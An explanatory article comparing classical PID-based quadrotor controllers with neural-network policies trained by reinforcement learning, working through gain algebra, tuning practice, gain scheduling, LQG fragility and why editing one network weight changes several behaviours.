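# How learned neural-network controllers and classical controllers compare when engineers must understand, correct and verify them

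## What are a classical and a learned controller?

A controller is a device or program that turns measurements of a machine, which control engineers call the *plant*, into commands for it. Examples include a thermostat and the software that keeps a drone level. For a classical controller, engineers write a formula and choose the values of its few adjustable numbers, called *gains*. In a learned controller, a neural network replaces the formula, and a training program sets the network's adjustable numbers, called *weights*. There are often thousands of them.

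Small quadrotors, helicopters with four rotors, are useful for comparing the two kinds of controller because both can run on the same hardware. Researchers often use the Crazyflie, a Bitcraze quadrotor that weighs roughly 30 to 45 grams, or PX4, open-source autopilot software for drones of many sizes.

### Feedback and the PID law

Suppose a pilot commands a quadrotor to hover one metre above the floor. The target height, r, is one metre, and sensors and an estimation program supply the measured height, y. The controller calculates the error, e = r − y, and uses it to compute a command, u, for the motors. The motors change the height, the sensors measure the new height, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times a second. The controller and the drone, called the *plant*, form a *closed loop*, in which each command affects the next measurement. The drone's motion therefore depends on both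 the controller's formula and the plant, so the same formula with the same gains moves a heavier drone differently.

Åström and Hägglund (2020) write in *PID Control* that feedback can make a system insensitive to disturbances and stabilise unstable plants. They also note that it can cause instability and that it carries sensor noise into the commands.

The commonest feedback formula is the PID law, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

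u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The proportional term pushes harder when the present error is larger. The integral term adds up past error and keeps changing the command as long as any error remains. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, so it brakes the drone as it approaches its target. The gains of the three terms are Kp, Ki and Kd, respectively.

When a small weight is hung under a hovering drone, proportional action alone leaves the drone somewhat below its target, because it can sustain the extra thrust only while there is an error. Integral action removes this offset, and *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) gives a short proof: if the command and the error both settle to constant values, the accumulated error must have stopped changing, which can happen only if the error is zero. The proof also holds for nonlinear plants, provided that the loop settles.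 The book describes the derivative term as a forecast, because the proportional and derivative terms together equal Kp times the error predicted by straight-line extrapolation Kd/Kp seconds ahead.

Åström and Murray quote a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper-making, 97% of which used PID. The code on a real machine does more than compute the three terms. For example, it filters noise and stops the integral from building up while the motors are at their limit. The Crazyflie's firmware also computes the derivative from the measurement instead of the error, so that a sudden change of target does not jolt the motors, according to Bitcraze's *Controllers in the Crazyflie*.

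### The quadrotor cascade

All four rotors of an ordinary quadrotor push along the same axis of its body, so the aircraft must tilt to move sideways. Engineers handle this with a *cascaded controller*, a set of nested loops in which each outer loop sets the target for a faster loop inside it. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show the standard four-level layout, and the Crazyflie's default controller has the same levels, with a PID controller at each.

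| Loop | What it outputs | Type in PX4 | Frequency on the Crazyflie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Target velocity | P | 100 Hz |
| Velocity | Target acceleration, which PX4 converts into thrust and tilt | PID | 100 Hz |
| Attitude (tilt and heading) | Target rotation rate | P | 500 Hz |
| Rotation rate | Turning commands, which a final step divides among the motors | PID | 500 Hz |

If the drone is half a metre south of its target, the position loop multiplies that distance by its gain. A gain of 1 per second gives a northward velocity target of 0.5 m/s. The velocity loop compares this target with the actual velocity and outputs an acceleration, which a geometric calculation converts into a total thrust and a forward tilt. The attitude loop converts the difference between this tilt and the actual tilt into a rotation rate. The rate loop then speeds up the rear motors and slows the front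 ones until the drone is turning at that rate.

Everything that passes from one loop to the next is a physical quantity with a unit, so an engineer can plot it against what the aircraft did. Other software can also send commands at any level. On the Crazyflie, an external rotation-rate target activates only the rate loop, while an attitude target activates both the attitude and rate loops. Many learned controllers connect to the system this way.

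### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

A learned controller is a *policy*, a function from observations to commands. It is usually a feedforward network, which passes a list of numbers through several layers. Each layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), though the last often omits the ReLU. Here x is the incoming list, W is a grid of weights and b is a list of offsets. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Different numbers are set to zero in different situations, so the network's effective gains change from one region of flight to another. Without ReLU, the layers would combine into one, with a fixed gain from every input to every output.

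*A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a small learned controller, a neural network that flew a 1.2 kg quadrotor. It has 15 inputs, layers of 64 and 32 units, and four outputs, one for each motor. The inputs are three numbers for position error, six for orientation, three for velocity and three for rotation rate, according to *Neural Networks*, the PX4 manual page for the resulting software module. One pass through the network takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on the flight controller's processor.

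None of those inputs records the past, so this network has nothing that accumulates error as the integral term does. Other designs do include a history, such as the one in *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues, 2026), whose inputs include past estimates and past commands. Some researchers use recurrent networks, which carry a few internal numbers from each step to the next.

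No engineer chooses the weights by hand. In *reinforcement learning*, a program runs the policy in a simulator, scores each moment of flight with a number called the reward, and adjusts the weights so that the total reward rises. Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Crazyflie policy to hold position with this reward:

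r = 4 − 30‖p‖² − 3‖v‖² − 2ψ² − 0.5‖ω‖² − (ΔT)² − 0.5‖Δω_cmd‖² − 100·[crash]

Here p is the distance from the target in metres, v the velocity, ψ the heading error and ω the rotation rate. The two Δ terms penalise abrupt changes in the commanded thrust and rotation rate, and the 4 is a bonus for every step without a crash. A drone that hovers motionless 20 cm from its target loses 1.2 of those 4 points at each step.

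Saj and colleagues simulated 8,192 quadrotors in parallel. Each episode lasted at most five seconds and ended early if the drone strayed more than 0.6 m. They trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Hegre and Gräfe also used with their colleagues. PPO tries slightly random commands, makes those that led to more reward than expected more likely, and discourages large changes to the policy in any single update.

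The reward has coefficients that an engineer can read almost as easily as gains. To make the flight calmer, the engineer can raise the penalty on rotation from 0.5 to 1. But the coefficients only affect training, so the aircraft flies exactly as before until the engineer retrains the policy, which may change every weight.

Classical controllers can also be tuned automatically using a reward. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward function to train a network with three layers of 256 units and to tune a classical controller with a position loop and an attitude loop. Tuning the classical controller sets eight gains, each tied to a particular loop and axis, while training the network sets the network's parameters.

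Simulators never match the real aircraft exactly, and a policy that fits the simulated drone too closely may fly the real one badly. The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, in which the training program varies the physics from one simulated drone to the next. Gräfe and colleagues varied the mass by up to 10%, the inertia, motor response and thrust by up to 20%, and the centre of gravity by up to a centimetre. In a hover test on the real Crazyflie, the policy trained without randomisation averaged 285 mm from its target, mostly because of errors in height, while the policy trained with full randomisation averaged 43 mm. When they made the ranges 50% wider, the average distance rose to 71 mm.

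### Whole cascade or outer loop only

Hegre's network replaces every loop in the table above and the step that divides the commands among the motors. So does the Crazyflie policy of Gräfe and colleagues, which has four layers of 32 units. Researchers call such policies end-to-end. A third end-to-end policy, RAPTOR, is a small recurrent network. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025, *RAPTOR*) used it to fly ten different quadrotors, from 32 g to 2.4 kg, without retraining it. PX4 now offers both RAPTOR and a generic network module, and PX4's *Neural Network Control* marks both as experimental. Pilots keep the classical controller as a fallback. Hegre and colleagues, for example, used it to take off and land, and switched to the network in mid-air.

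Most learned quadrotor controllers output a total thrust and three rotation-rate targets and leave the motors to a classical inner loop, as Eschmann and colleagues point out. The policy of Saj and colleagues, for example, runs fifty times a second on a computer off the aircraft and sends its targets to the Crazyflie, whose onboard PID rate loops track them. They chose this split for modularity, so that fast stabilisation stays with a part that already works reliably. *SkyDreamer* (2025), a paper on drone racing, argues instead for sending commands straight to the motors, because a motor's response is generally easier to model than an inner loop's behaviour, which makes the simulation simpler.

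The split also helps engineers maintain the aircraft, because they can compare the rotation-rate target with the rate that the gyroscope measured. If the aircraft followed its targets closely and still flew badly, the fault is outside the inner loop. An end-to-end network has no such target between its inputs and the motors for engineers to check.

### Five tasks for an engineer

*Interpretability* is how well an engineer can tell from a controller's contents what it will do and why. *Editability* is how reliably an engineer can change one chosen behaviour and leave the rest as it was. Both notions stay vague until somebody has a job to do, so suppose that a quadrotor overshoots whenever it stops after a fast run. The engineer in charge faces five tasks:

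1. Predict behaviour: work out from the gains or weights how the aircraft will move in a situation that nobody has flown yet.
2. Locate the cause of the fault, which may lie in the position loop, the rate loop, a worn motor or the state estimate.
3. Choose a change: which number to alter, in which direction and by how much.
4. Confine its effect, so that the overshoot goes and hovering, climbing and slow flight stay as they were. An edit that manages this has *locality*.
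5. Confirm the result, by test or by proof.

Prediction and location depend on interpretability, and the other three tasks on editability. Research on language models gives a reason to separate locating a cause from choosing a change. Researchers often check that they have found where a network stores a fact by editing that spot and watching the output change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit does not show that the spot was the best one to edit, or that the edit had to be made there. A simpler version of the problem occurs in classical cascades, where an overshoot in position may call for a change in the rate loop. PX4's *Multicopter PID Tuning Guide (Manual/Basic)* tells users to tune that loop first because it affects all the others.

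A readable controller can be hard to edit. Åström and Hägglund cite a 1993 industrial report that more than 30% of installed controllers were running in manual mode and about a quarter of loops still had their default settings. They also plot which combinations of the three PID gains keep one simple plant stable. The stable region ends in a sharp edge, which they call the "derivative cliff", and a modest change of gains near it can make the loop unstable. A controller made of explicit rules can also be hard to read. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues observe in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a policy made entirely of if-then rules can have too many of them to be interpretable.

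Engineers can sometimes steer a network's behavior even when they cannot understand how it works. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports experiments on large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot motion. Activating a few internal units associated with words such as "slow" or "up" changed the speed or height of a robot's movements without retraining.

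In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) changed the behavior of an end-to-end quadrotor policy for flying to a goal among obstacles, without changing its weights. They edited the numbers passing between two of its layers. A second network re-expressed these numbers as a list in which only a few entries are active at once, and they picked out the entries that correlated with quantities such as velocity. A small additional policy then rescaled and shifted those entries at every step. This made the drones follow set speed profiles, hold a square formation and keep away from surveillance cameras that were not part of the original training.

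That is real control over an opaque network, but it is less direct than adjusting a parameter. Das and colleagues had to write a new reward and train a new steering policy for each behaviour, so reinforcement learning determined the change. They took this approach partly to avoid the revalidation that retraining the original network would require. The original weights stayed fixed, but the drones flew differently, so test flights of the unsteered policy cannot validate the steered one.

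## What does each gain of a classical controller mean?

In a quadrotor's cascaded controller, the attitude loop and the rate loop each have one gain that matters most. An engineer can work out what these two gains do with a few lines of algebra before the aircraft flies.

### Speed and damping from two gains

Consider rotation about one axis, such as roll. Let θ be the roll angle, ω the rotation rate and J the moment of inertia, which measures how strongly the airframe resists a change in its rotation. The rate loop computes a torque, u, and the attitude loop supplies the rate target:

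u = J·kr·(ω_target − ω)

ω_target = ka·(θ_target − θ)

Torque equals inertia times angular acceleration. If the motors deliver the torque at once, J cancels, and combining the two lines gives

θ″ + kr·θ′ + kr·ka·θ = kr·ka·θ_target

where each prime stands for one differentiation with respect to time. A weight on a spring with a damper obeys the same equation, which textbooks write as

θ″ + 2ζωn·θ′ + ωn²·θ = ωn²·θ_target

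The natural frequency, ωn, sets how quickly the motion unfolds. The damping ratio, ζ, sets how it ends: at 1 or above, the drone settles at the new angle without overshooting, and below 1 it swings past and comes back. Matching the two equations term by term gives

ωn = √(kr·ka) and ζ = ½·√(kr/ka)

| Case | Effective kr (per second) | ka (per second) | ωn (rad/s) | ζ | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
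| Starting design | 20 | 5 | 10 | 1 | None |
| ka doubled | 20 | 10 | 14.1 | 0.71 | About 4% |
| kr doubled | 40 | 5 | 14.1 | 1.41 | None |
| Inertia up by half | 13.3 | 5 | 8.2 | 0.82 | About 1% |
| Inertia up by half, rate gain × 1.5 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 1 | None |

The product of the gains sets the speed of the response, and their ratio sets the damping. An engineer can also calculate the gains from a desired natural frequency and damping ratio. For 12 rad/s and 0.9, kr = 2ζωn = 21.6 and ka = ωn/(2ζ) = 6.7.

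The last two rows of the table describe a change of hardware. If an added payload raises the inertia by half, the code still multiplies by the old J, so its torque produces only two-thirds of the intended acceleration and the effective kr falls from 20 to 13.3. Multiplying the rate gain by 1.5 restores the design exactly, and the engineer needs only the new inertia to find that factor.

Real autopilots add to this simple design. ArduPilot's *Copter Attitude Control* describes the same two loops in another open-source autopilot, except that its attitude loop replaces the straight line between error and target rate with a square-root curve. In the simple design, only an attitude error produces a rate target, so a drone rolling steadily at 100° per second with ka = 5 must trail its target by 20°. PX4 removes this lag by passing the target through a reference model, a small simulated system with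 a damping ratio of 1, and adding the model's rotation rate to the rate target. The response to a pilot's command then depends largely on the reference model, while ka still governs how the drone recovers from a gust.

Raising kr too far makes the drone shake, because motors take time to change speed. The algebra leaves out this delay, so it shows only that raising kr improves both speed and damping. If the torque approaches its commanded value with a time constant τ, the rate loop by itself has a damping ratio of 1/(2√(kr·τ)). With τ = 0.02 s, the damping ratio falls from 0.79 at a kr of 20 to 0.40 at a kr of 80, and at the higher gain the drone shakes about nine times a second after each disturbance until the motion dies out. An engineer who leaves the motors out of the model cannot predict the kr above which damping starts to get worse.

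### Symptoms in flight

PX4's *Multicopter PID Tuning Guide (Manual/Advanced)* lists what a pilot notices when one of the rate loop's three gains is wrong.

| Rate-loop gain | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional (P or K) | Slow reactions, and a drift that the pilot must keep correcting | Fast oscillations |
| Integral (I) | A drone tilted to about 45° drifts back, and the log shows a lasting gap between target and actual rate | Slow oscillations |
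| Derivative (D) | Overshoot after a sudden command | Twitchy and perhaps hot motors, because this term amplifies sensor noise |

The motor-lag formula predicts the fast oscillations. The slow ones arise because the integral term takes time to build up and just as long to unwind. The frequency of an oscillation therefore helps engineers judge which gain to reduce.

To test a setting, the pilot hovers, flicks the roll stick to one side and quickly brings it back. The drone should follow at once without overshooting. PX4 recommends running this test in Acro mode, in which the stick commands a rotation rate and bypasses the attitude loop. In Stabilized mode the stick commands an angle, which makes the drone easier to fly but makes it much harder to tell whether the rate loop or the attitude loop is causing a fault.

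PX4 advises raising gains by 20–30% at a time, and by 5–10% for the final adjustments. Steps of that size are manageable partly because the formulas contain square roots. Raising ka by 25% raises the natural frequency by only 12% and lowers the damping ratio by 11%. In the starting design from the first table, this change produces an overshoot of about 0.2%, so the pilot can stop well before the drone becomes hard to fly.

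Most owners never tune the gains by hand, since PX4 recommends its automatic tuner for most aircraft. What each gain means is clear only to someone who knows the loop structure. In the forum post *ArduPilot's use of Cascading PID loops*, a user without training in process control complains that manual tuning takes significant understanding and that ArduPilot's log-review website covers only the inner loop. Another user replies that automatic tuning works well and that the outer navigation loops rarely need attention.

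### One gain that carries a tune to another airframe

PX4 accepts the rate controller's gains in two mathematically equivalent forms. With e for the rate error and y for the measured rate, they are:

Parallel: u = P·e + I·∫e dt − D·dy/dt

Standard: u = K·(e + I·∫e dt − D·dy/dt)

Parallel gains of P = 0.15, I = 0.3 and D = 0.003 describe the same controller as standard gains of K = 0.15, I = 2 and D = 0.02. In the standard form, K alone sets the controller's strength, while I and D express only timing. D is a time in seconds, and I is one divided by a time in seconds.

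Suppose an engineer moves this tune to a frame with the same motors and 1.5 times the inertia. Every torque must be 1.5 times as large. The engineer would have to change all three gains in the parallel form, but only K in the standard form, raising it to 0.225. This is why PX4 suggests starting from the gains of a drone of similar size and inertia and adjusting only K. This works when a change only scales the response. Slower motors also change the response's timing, so the engineer would have to revisit I and D.

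### Why the loops need different speeds

The damping ratio ζ depends only on kr/ka, the ratio of the rate loop's speed to the attitude loop's. If the rate loop is four times as fast as the attitude loop, ζ is 1. If they are equally fast, ζ is 0.5 and the drone overshoots by 16%. The drone overshoots because the attitude loop sets a target rotation rate as if the drone could reach it immediately. This target falls as the drone nears the desired angle, but when the rate loop is slow, the drone's rotation lags behind the target. The drone is therefore still turning when it reaches the desired angle, and it swings past.

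*Five Rules*, a class handout on process control, says the inner loop should be at least five times as fast as the outer one, "to keep coupled or cascade loops from fighting among themselves". In the two-gain model, a factor of five gives a damping ratio of 1.12, which leaves a small margin for motor lag. MathWorks also says that a cascade works properly only if the inner loop is much faster than the outer one.

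The cascade structure also determines the order of tuning. According to *A General Design Methodology for Fractional Cascade Control Systems*, engineers in industry typically disconnect the outer loop, tune the inner loop for a fast response to disturbances, then reconnect and tune the outer loop. PX4 uses the same inner-to-outer order across four levels, starting with the rate loop.

The order also matters for later edits. Changing ka does not affect the rate loop's own response, but changing kr alters both the rate loop and the damping of the attitude loop outside it. In the starting design, halving kr from 20 to 10 lowers ζ to 0.71. An engineer who repairs one loop in a cascade therefore has to check every loop outside it, but not the loops inside it.

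### Gain scheduling

Fixed gains suit one operating condition. When the plant changes predictably, an engineer can vary the gains with a measured quantity, a method called *gain scheduling*.

PX4's controller for fixed-wing aircraft, for example, adjusts its output for airspeed. A given aileron deflection produces a rolling torque proportional to the square of the airspeed, so an aeroplane with fixed gains chosen for cruising would oscillate at high speed and follow commands poorly at low speed. PX4 therefore multiplies the output of the proportional and integral terms by (V₀/V)², where V is the measured airspeed and V₀ is the speed at which the engineer tuned the aircraft. For V₀ = 20 m/s, the factor is 1.78 at 15 m/s and 0.64 at 25 m/s. Another term cancels the air's resistance to rolling. The deflection it needs varies as 1/V, so PX4 multiplies it by V₀/V. Physics fixes both exponents,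 so V₀ is the only value in this scaling that the engineer chooses, but the scaling's accuracy depends on the airspeed sensor.

More often, engineers build a schedule from separate designs. They pick several operating conditions, approximate the plant near each with a linear model, design a linear controller for each model and blend the controllers. Leith and Leithead, in *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design*, attribute much of the method's popularity to this "divide and conquer" approach, because design tools for linear systems are much better developed than those for nonlinear ones. Another reason they give is that safety certification often relies on linear methods, and developing new procedures for nonlinear ones could be prohibitively expensive.

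In their lecture *Gain Scheduling*, Bernhardsson and Åström simulate a loop that regulates flow through a strongly nonlinear valve. With fixed gains, the loop is either too slow or unstable. When they insert a crude inverse of the valve's curve after the controller, the same loop handles steps near flows of 0.2, 1 and 5.

Each set of gains in a schedule keeps its ordinary meaning while the aircraft stays near the matching flight condition. Moving between conditions is riskier because changing the gains can itself cause instability. For example, a lightly damped drone's swings can grow if its attitude gain is high whenever it swings back towards level and low whenever it swings away, although neither gain would make them grow if held fixed. The high gain speeds up each return, and the low gain then does less to stop the swing on the other side. If the high gain is twice the low one and there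 is no damping, each swing is about 1.4 times as wide as the one before.

Shamma and Athans, in *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*, warn that without a sound analysis, gain-scheduled designs have no guarantee of even basic stability. The 1992 article *Gain Scheduling* quotes the working rule "schedule on a slow variable". Theorems guarantee stability when the operating conditions change slowly enough, but Leith and Leithead observe that engineers often invoke these theorems and rarely calculate how slow is slow enough for their plant. A chapter of *The Control Handbook* (Taylor & Francis, 2017) adds that during a transition the plant may be far from every condition for which the engineers designed a controller.

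A ReLU network's effective gains also vary by region, but in a gain schedule an engineer chooses the regions and can print the gains for each.

### When a gain stops meaning what it says on paper

Every result so far assumes that the motors can produce what the controller commands. If kr is 20 and the rotation rate is 10 rad/s away from its target, the controller commands an angular acceleration of 200 rad/s². If the motors can produce only 100 rad/s², the drone behaves at that moment as if kr were 10. Limits inside the cascade can also remove a gain's effect entirely. With ka = 5 and a maximum rotation rate of 200° per second, the attitude gain affects the rate target only while the attitude error is below 40°.

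Saturation also makes one axis depend on another. PX4 gives vertical thrust priority, so horizontal thrust is limited to √(T_max² − T_z²), where T_max is the maximum thrust and T_z is the vertical thrust. A drone that climbs with 80% of its maximum thrust can apply at most 60% sideways, and at 95% it can apply at most 31%. The aircraft then holds its course less firmly, even though its position and velocity gains have not changed.

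At low thrust, a strong roll command may require one motor to produce less than zero thrust. PX4 can either reduce the roll torque, which leaves a drone at zero throttle unable to correct its attitude, or raise the total thrust, an option called airmode. With airmode on, a roll or pitch proportional gain that is too high can make the drone oscillate so strongly that it keeps climbing with the throttle at zero. A pilot would naturally suspect the altitude controller rather than that gain. PX4's instructions are to switch airmode off while tuning.

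The relation between motor command and thrust bends as well. PX4 models it as

thrust = f·s² + (1 − f)·s

where s is the motor command, both quantities run from 0 to 1, and f is a parameter that the user sets. In one set of thrust measurements that PX4 shows, f = 0.7 fits best. The slope of that curve is 1 at half throttle and 1.56 at 90% throttle. If the software assumes a straight line, the effective rate gain near full throttle is therefore 56% higher than at half throttle, and a drone that hovers perfectly may oscillate when it climbs hard. Here too the symptom identifies the parameter: oscillation at high throttle means that f is too low, and oscillation at low throttle means that it is too high. A user without a thrust stand can start at 0.3 and raise f by 0.1 at a time. The rate gains may need retuning afterwards.

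### Coupled loops

The two-gain model treats roll as independent of the other axes, but on many plants each command affects several measurements. An aeroplane that pitches up gains height and loses speed, while more throttle raises both. If one loop held altitude with pitch and another held speed with throttle, each would disturb the other, and neither gain could be interpreted on its own.

Engineers can sometimes recover the meaning of each gain by regulating different quantities. PX4's fixed-wing controller converts height and speed into energy. Throttle changes the aircraft's total energy, and pitch exchanges height for speed at roughly constant energy. The throttle loop therefore regulates total energy, and the pitch loop regulates the balance between height and speed. A single weight sets how strongly speed counts relative to height in the pitch loop, from 0 for height only to 2 for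 speed only. This separation between the loops ends when the throttle reaches its limit. At the default weight, an aircraft that cannot reach its commanded speed holds its altitude and flies slower.

Testing one loop at a time can also mislead an engineer when the plant is coupled. NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value* (2025), a workshop lecture, describes a plant with two inputs and two outputs, in which the second input affects the first output ten times as strongly as the first input does. Both loops have a gain of 1. An engineer can multiply either gain by any positive number without making the system unstable, and can change both together almost as freely. But if a fraction δ of the first command leaks into the second input, the closed-loop equation becomes s² + (2 + 10δ)·s + 1 = 0. When a fifth of the command leaks with its sign reversed, δ = −0.2,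 so the damping term vanishes and the system oscillates indefinitely. Varying the two gains would not have revealed this problem. NASA notes that the engineer must decide whether such a leak is physically plausible.

The lecture's second example has a single loop and a flexible structure that vibrates at 13 rad/s with hardly any damping. One controller responds slowly and filters out high frequencies. The other is twice as quick because it has a notch filter, which removes a narrow band of frequencies around the vibration. The notch frequency is easy to interpret because it should equal the frequency of the structure. Yet the quick controller becomes unstable when the structure's frequency and damping differ from their assumed values by about 3.7%, while the slow one tolerates a difference of about 63%. The usual stability margins do not reflect the full difference, and the quick controller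 scores better on one of them.

### Controllers that come out of an optimisation

Many classical controllers have no hand-set gains. An engineer who uses linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control specifies a linear model of the plant, penalties for errors and control effort, and the expected strength of disturbances and sensor noise. A program then computes an estimator, which reconstructs the quantities that no sensor measures, and the gains that act on the estimates.

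Such a controller with 20 internal states, six measurements and four commands may hold 400 + 120 + 80 = 600 numbers. An engineer can rewrite it in different internal coordinates, which changes most of these numbers without changing the controller's behaviour. A single number therefore has a meaning only if the coordinates do. The coordinates that the LQG calculation produces usually do, because each state is an estimate of some quantity in the model, such as a speed or an angle. Software that compresses the controller can destroy that correspondence.

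LQG controllers are optimal for the stated model, and it is tempting to expect them to cope with small errors in it. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, credit John Doyle with the first proof, in 1978, that they may not. Doyle used an unstable plant with two states and one sensor. The engineer chooses q, the price of errors, and σ, the assumed strength of disturbances. The optimal feedback gains both equal f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the estimator's gains both equal d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Now let the real actuator be m times as strong as the model assumes. The closed loop can be stable only if

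1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)·d·f > 0

The first condition requires m to be less than 1 + 1/(d·f). With q = σ = 60, both f and d are 10, so an actuator more than 1% too strong makes the loop unstable. Larger values of q and σ shrink this tolerance towards zero, and even the smallest values raise it only to 6.25%. If a second sensor measured the other state, the same optimisation would produce a loop that stays stable with any actuator of more than half the modelled strength.

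Both q and σ have a clear meaning, and engineers at the time often raised them to try to make a design less sensitive. In this example, raising them makes the design more sensitive, so an engineer can know what a parameter stands for without knowing how it affects the closed loop.

Lee and colleagues note that control theorists have since developed methods that avoid this failure, although some plants are fragile under any controller. They studied controllers learned from recorded data, using a discrete-time variant of Doyle's plant with an unknown actuator strength. They derived a lower limit on the performance lost by any algorithm that turns the data into a linear controller. The limit is proportional to the sensitivity of performance to modelling errors, divided by the information in the data. In the variant, one number sets both the penalty on control effort and the sensor noise. When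 that number is small, dividing it by four makes performance about eight times as sensitive, so the same result requires about eight times as much data. Replacing the hand-built model with learning does not remove the difficulty, because much of it comes from the plant and the objective.

Tiny errors in a controller's own coefficients could also make the closed loop unstable. *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal* (Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1997) reached this conclusion about "vanishingly small perturbations" after examining controllers from several optimisation methods, including methods designed to tolerate errors in the plant model. One example, a published controller for a magnetic suspension, has fourteen coefficients ranging from about a thousand to almost 10¹⁸. By the paper's measure, it could tolerate a change of only 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ per cent.

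Makila replied a year later in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998). Makila objected that the problem was well known, that engineers could fix it by changing either the optimisation criterion or the implementation, and that Keel and Bhattacharyya had picked poor examples. In particular, Makila argued that their textbook criteria left out realistic design requirements. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed with all of these objections.

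Later calculations support much of Makila's case. *Fragility problem revisited*, published by Moreira and Basilio in 2007, shows that the change that destabilises the magnetic suspension is almost entirely an 80% cut in one of the smallest coefficients, whose value is 1,468. Keel and Bhattacharyya had divided the size of that change by the size of the whole list of coefficients, so the largest coefficients made the change look small. When Moreira and Basilio let every coefficient vary by the same percentage, the controller tolerated 6.58%. *The robustness of H-infinity control*, a thesis that tested the claim on a robot arm, reports a similar pattern. The arm's controller looked fragile by the 1997 measure, but the dangerous changes affected only the leading coefficients and exceeded 1000% of their values.

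One example remained fragile under the fairer measure. Keel and Bhattacharyya's first controller tolerates a change of 0.04% in its coefficients, or 0.14% once an error in its calculation is corrected. Moreira and Basilio trace this to the objective, which was to let the loop gain rise as far as possible before the system became unstable. The optimisation achieved this by removing nearly all the room for the gain to fall, so a drop of less than 1% would destabilise the loop. With an objective that protects against both rises and falls in gain, they obtained a simpler controller with a tolerance of 14.2%.

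In such a design, the settings an engineer can usefully read and change are in the objective, much as a learned policy's are in its reward. But the classical engineer can better predict what a change will do. In another of the 1997 examples, Moreira and Basilio changed one number in the objective's weighting function from 0.1 to 0.2. They could prove beforehand that this number would be the decay rate of the closed loop's slowest motion, so doubling it would make that motion die out twice as fast. The new controller also tolerated changes of 7.69% in its coefficients, up from 4.34%. An engineer who raises a penalty in a reinforcement-learning reward has no such formula for predicting the effect.

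## Why does changing one weight not change one behaviour?

The classical controller that Kunapuli and colleagues tuned has only eight gains to choose. Their network has 21 inputs, three hidden layers (the layers between inputs and outputs) of 256 units each, and four outputs. Each unit has one weight for every number that enters it, plus an offset, so the policy contains

(21·256 + 256) + 2·(256·256 + 256) + (256·4 + 4) = 138,244 numbers.

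The paper's total of 275,717 also includes the critic, a second network of almost the same size. The critic estimates future reward during training and is not used in flight.

Kunapuli and colleagues tested the classical controller with hand-tuned gains and with automatically tuned ones. They did not test a hand-tuned network because tuning one by hand is "not feasible". An engineer who changed each of the network's parameters once and flew a one-minute test after each change would need 96 days, and would still not know the effect of changing two together.

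Scale is only part of the difficulty, however, because side effects already appear in a network with two hidden units.

### A network with two hidden units

Consider a controller that turns a height error e, in metres, into a climb speed in metres per second:

π(e) = 2·ReLU(e + 1) − 1.5·ReLU(e − 1) − 2

The first unit switches on when e rises above −1, and the second when e rises above 1. Between those points the command is 2e, so the network acts like a proportional controller with a gain of 2. When the drone is more than a metre too low, the command rises by only 0.5 m/s for each further metre. When it is more than a metre too high, the command is always to descend at 2 m/s.

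Suppose an engineer wants the drone to climb at 2 m/s instead of 2.5 m/s when it is two metres too low. Changing a single number is enough, and the table compares the climb speeds, in m/s, for four ways to do it.

| Change | 1 m too high | On target | 1 m too low | 2 m too low | 4 m too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| First weight, from 2 to 1.833 | −2 | −0.17 | 1.67 | 2 | 2.67 |
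| Second weight, from −1.5 to −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Final offset, from −2 to −2.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Second unit's switching point, from 1 to 0.667 | −2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

Cutting the first weight makes the controller give a nonzero command at zero error. The drone therefore sinks when it is on target and settles 9 cm too low, where the new formula gives zero. Changing the offset instead leaves it 25 cm too low.

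Changing the second weight preserves every command for errors up to one metre, but holds the command at 2 m/s for all larger errors. This works if the engineer wanted a speed limit. If the engineer only wanted a gentler climb when the drone is two metres too low, the change has an unwanted effect, because a drone ten metres too low now also climbs at 2 m/s instead of 6.5 m/s.

To change the command around two metres and nowhere else, the engineer would have to add three units:

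−ReLU(e − 1.5) + 2·ReLU(e − 2) − ReLU(e − 2.5)

This sum is −0.5 at two metres and zero outside the range from 1.5 to 2.5 metres. The edit is perfectly local, but it produces poor control because the drone now climbs more slowly from two metres below its target than from 1.5 metres below.

Changing a classical gain also affects more than one command. Lowering a proportional gain from 1.25 to 1 reduces every command by a fifth, so the command at an error of two metres falls from 2.5 to 2 m/s. But the engineer knows this beforehand, knows that zero error still produces zero command, and can calculate that the drone will approach its target with a time constant of 1 second instead of 0.8. Unlike a gain, which changes one describable property of the whole response, a weight usually changes a mixture of properties that engineers have no name for.

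### Local gains

In larger ReLU networks, too, each hidden unit is either on or off in any given state, and as long as none of them switches, the commands are linear functions of the inputs. The coefficients of these functions are the network's *local gains*. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula, which for two hidden layers amounts to

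K = W₃·D₂·W₂·D₁·W₁

Here W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the grids of weights, and D₁ and D₂ are grids that keep the active units and set the others to zero. In the two-unit example, the local gain is 0 when both units are off, 2 when only the first is on, and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 when both are on.

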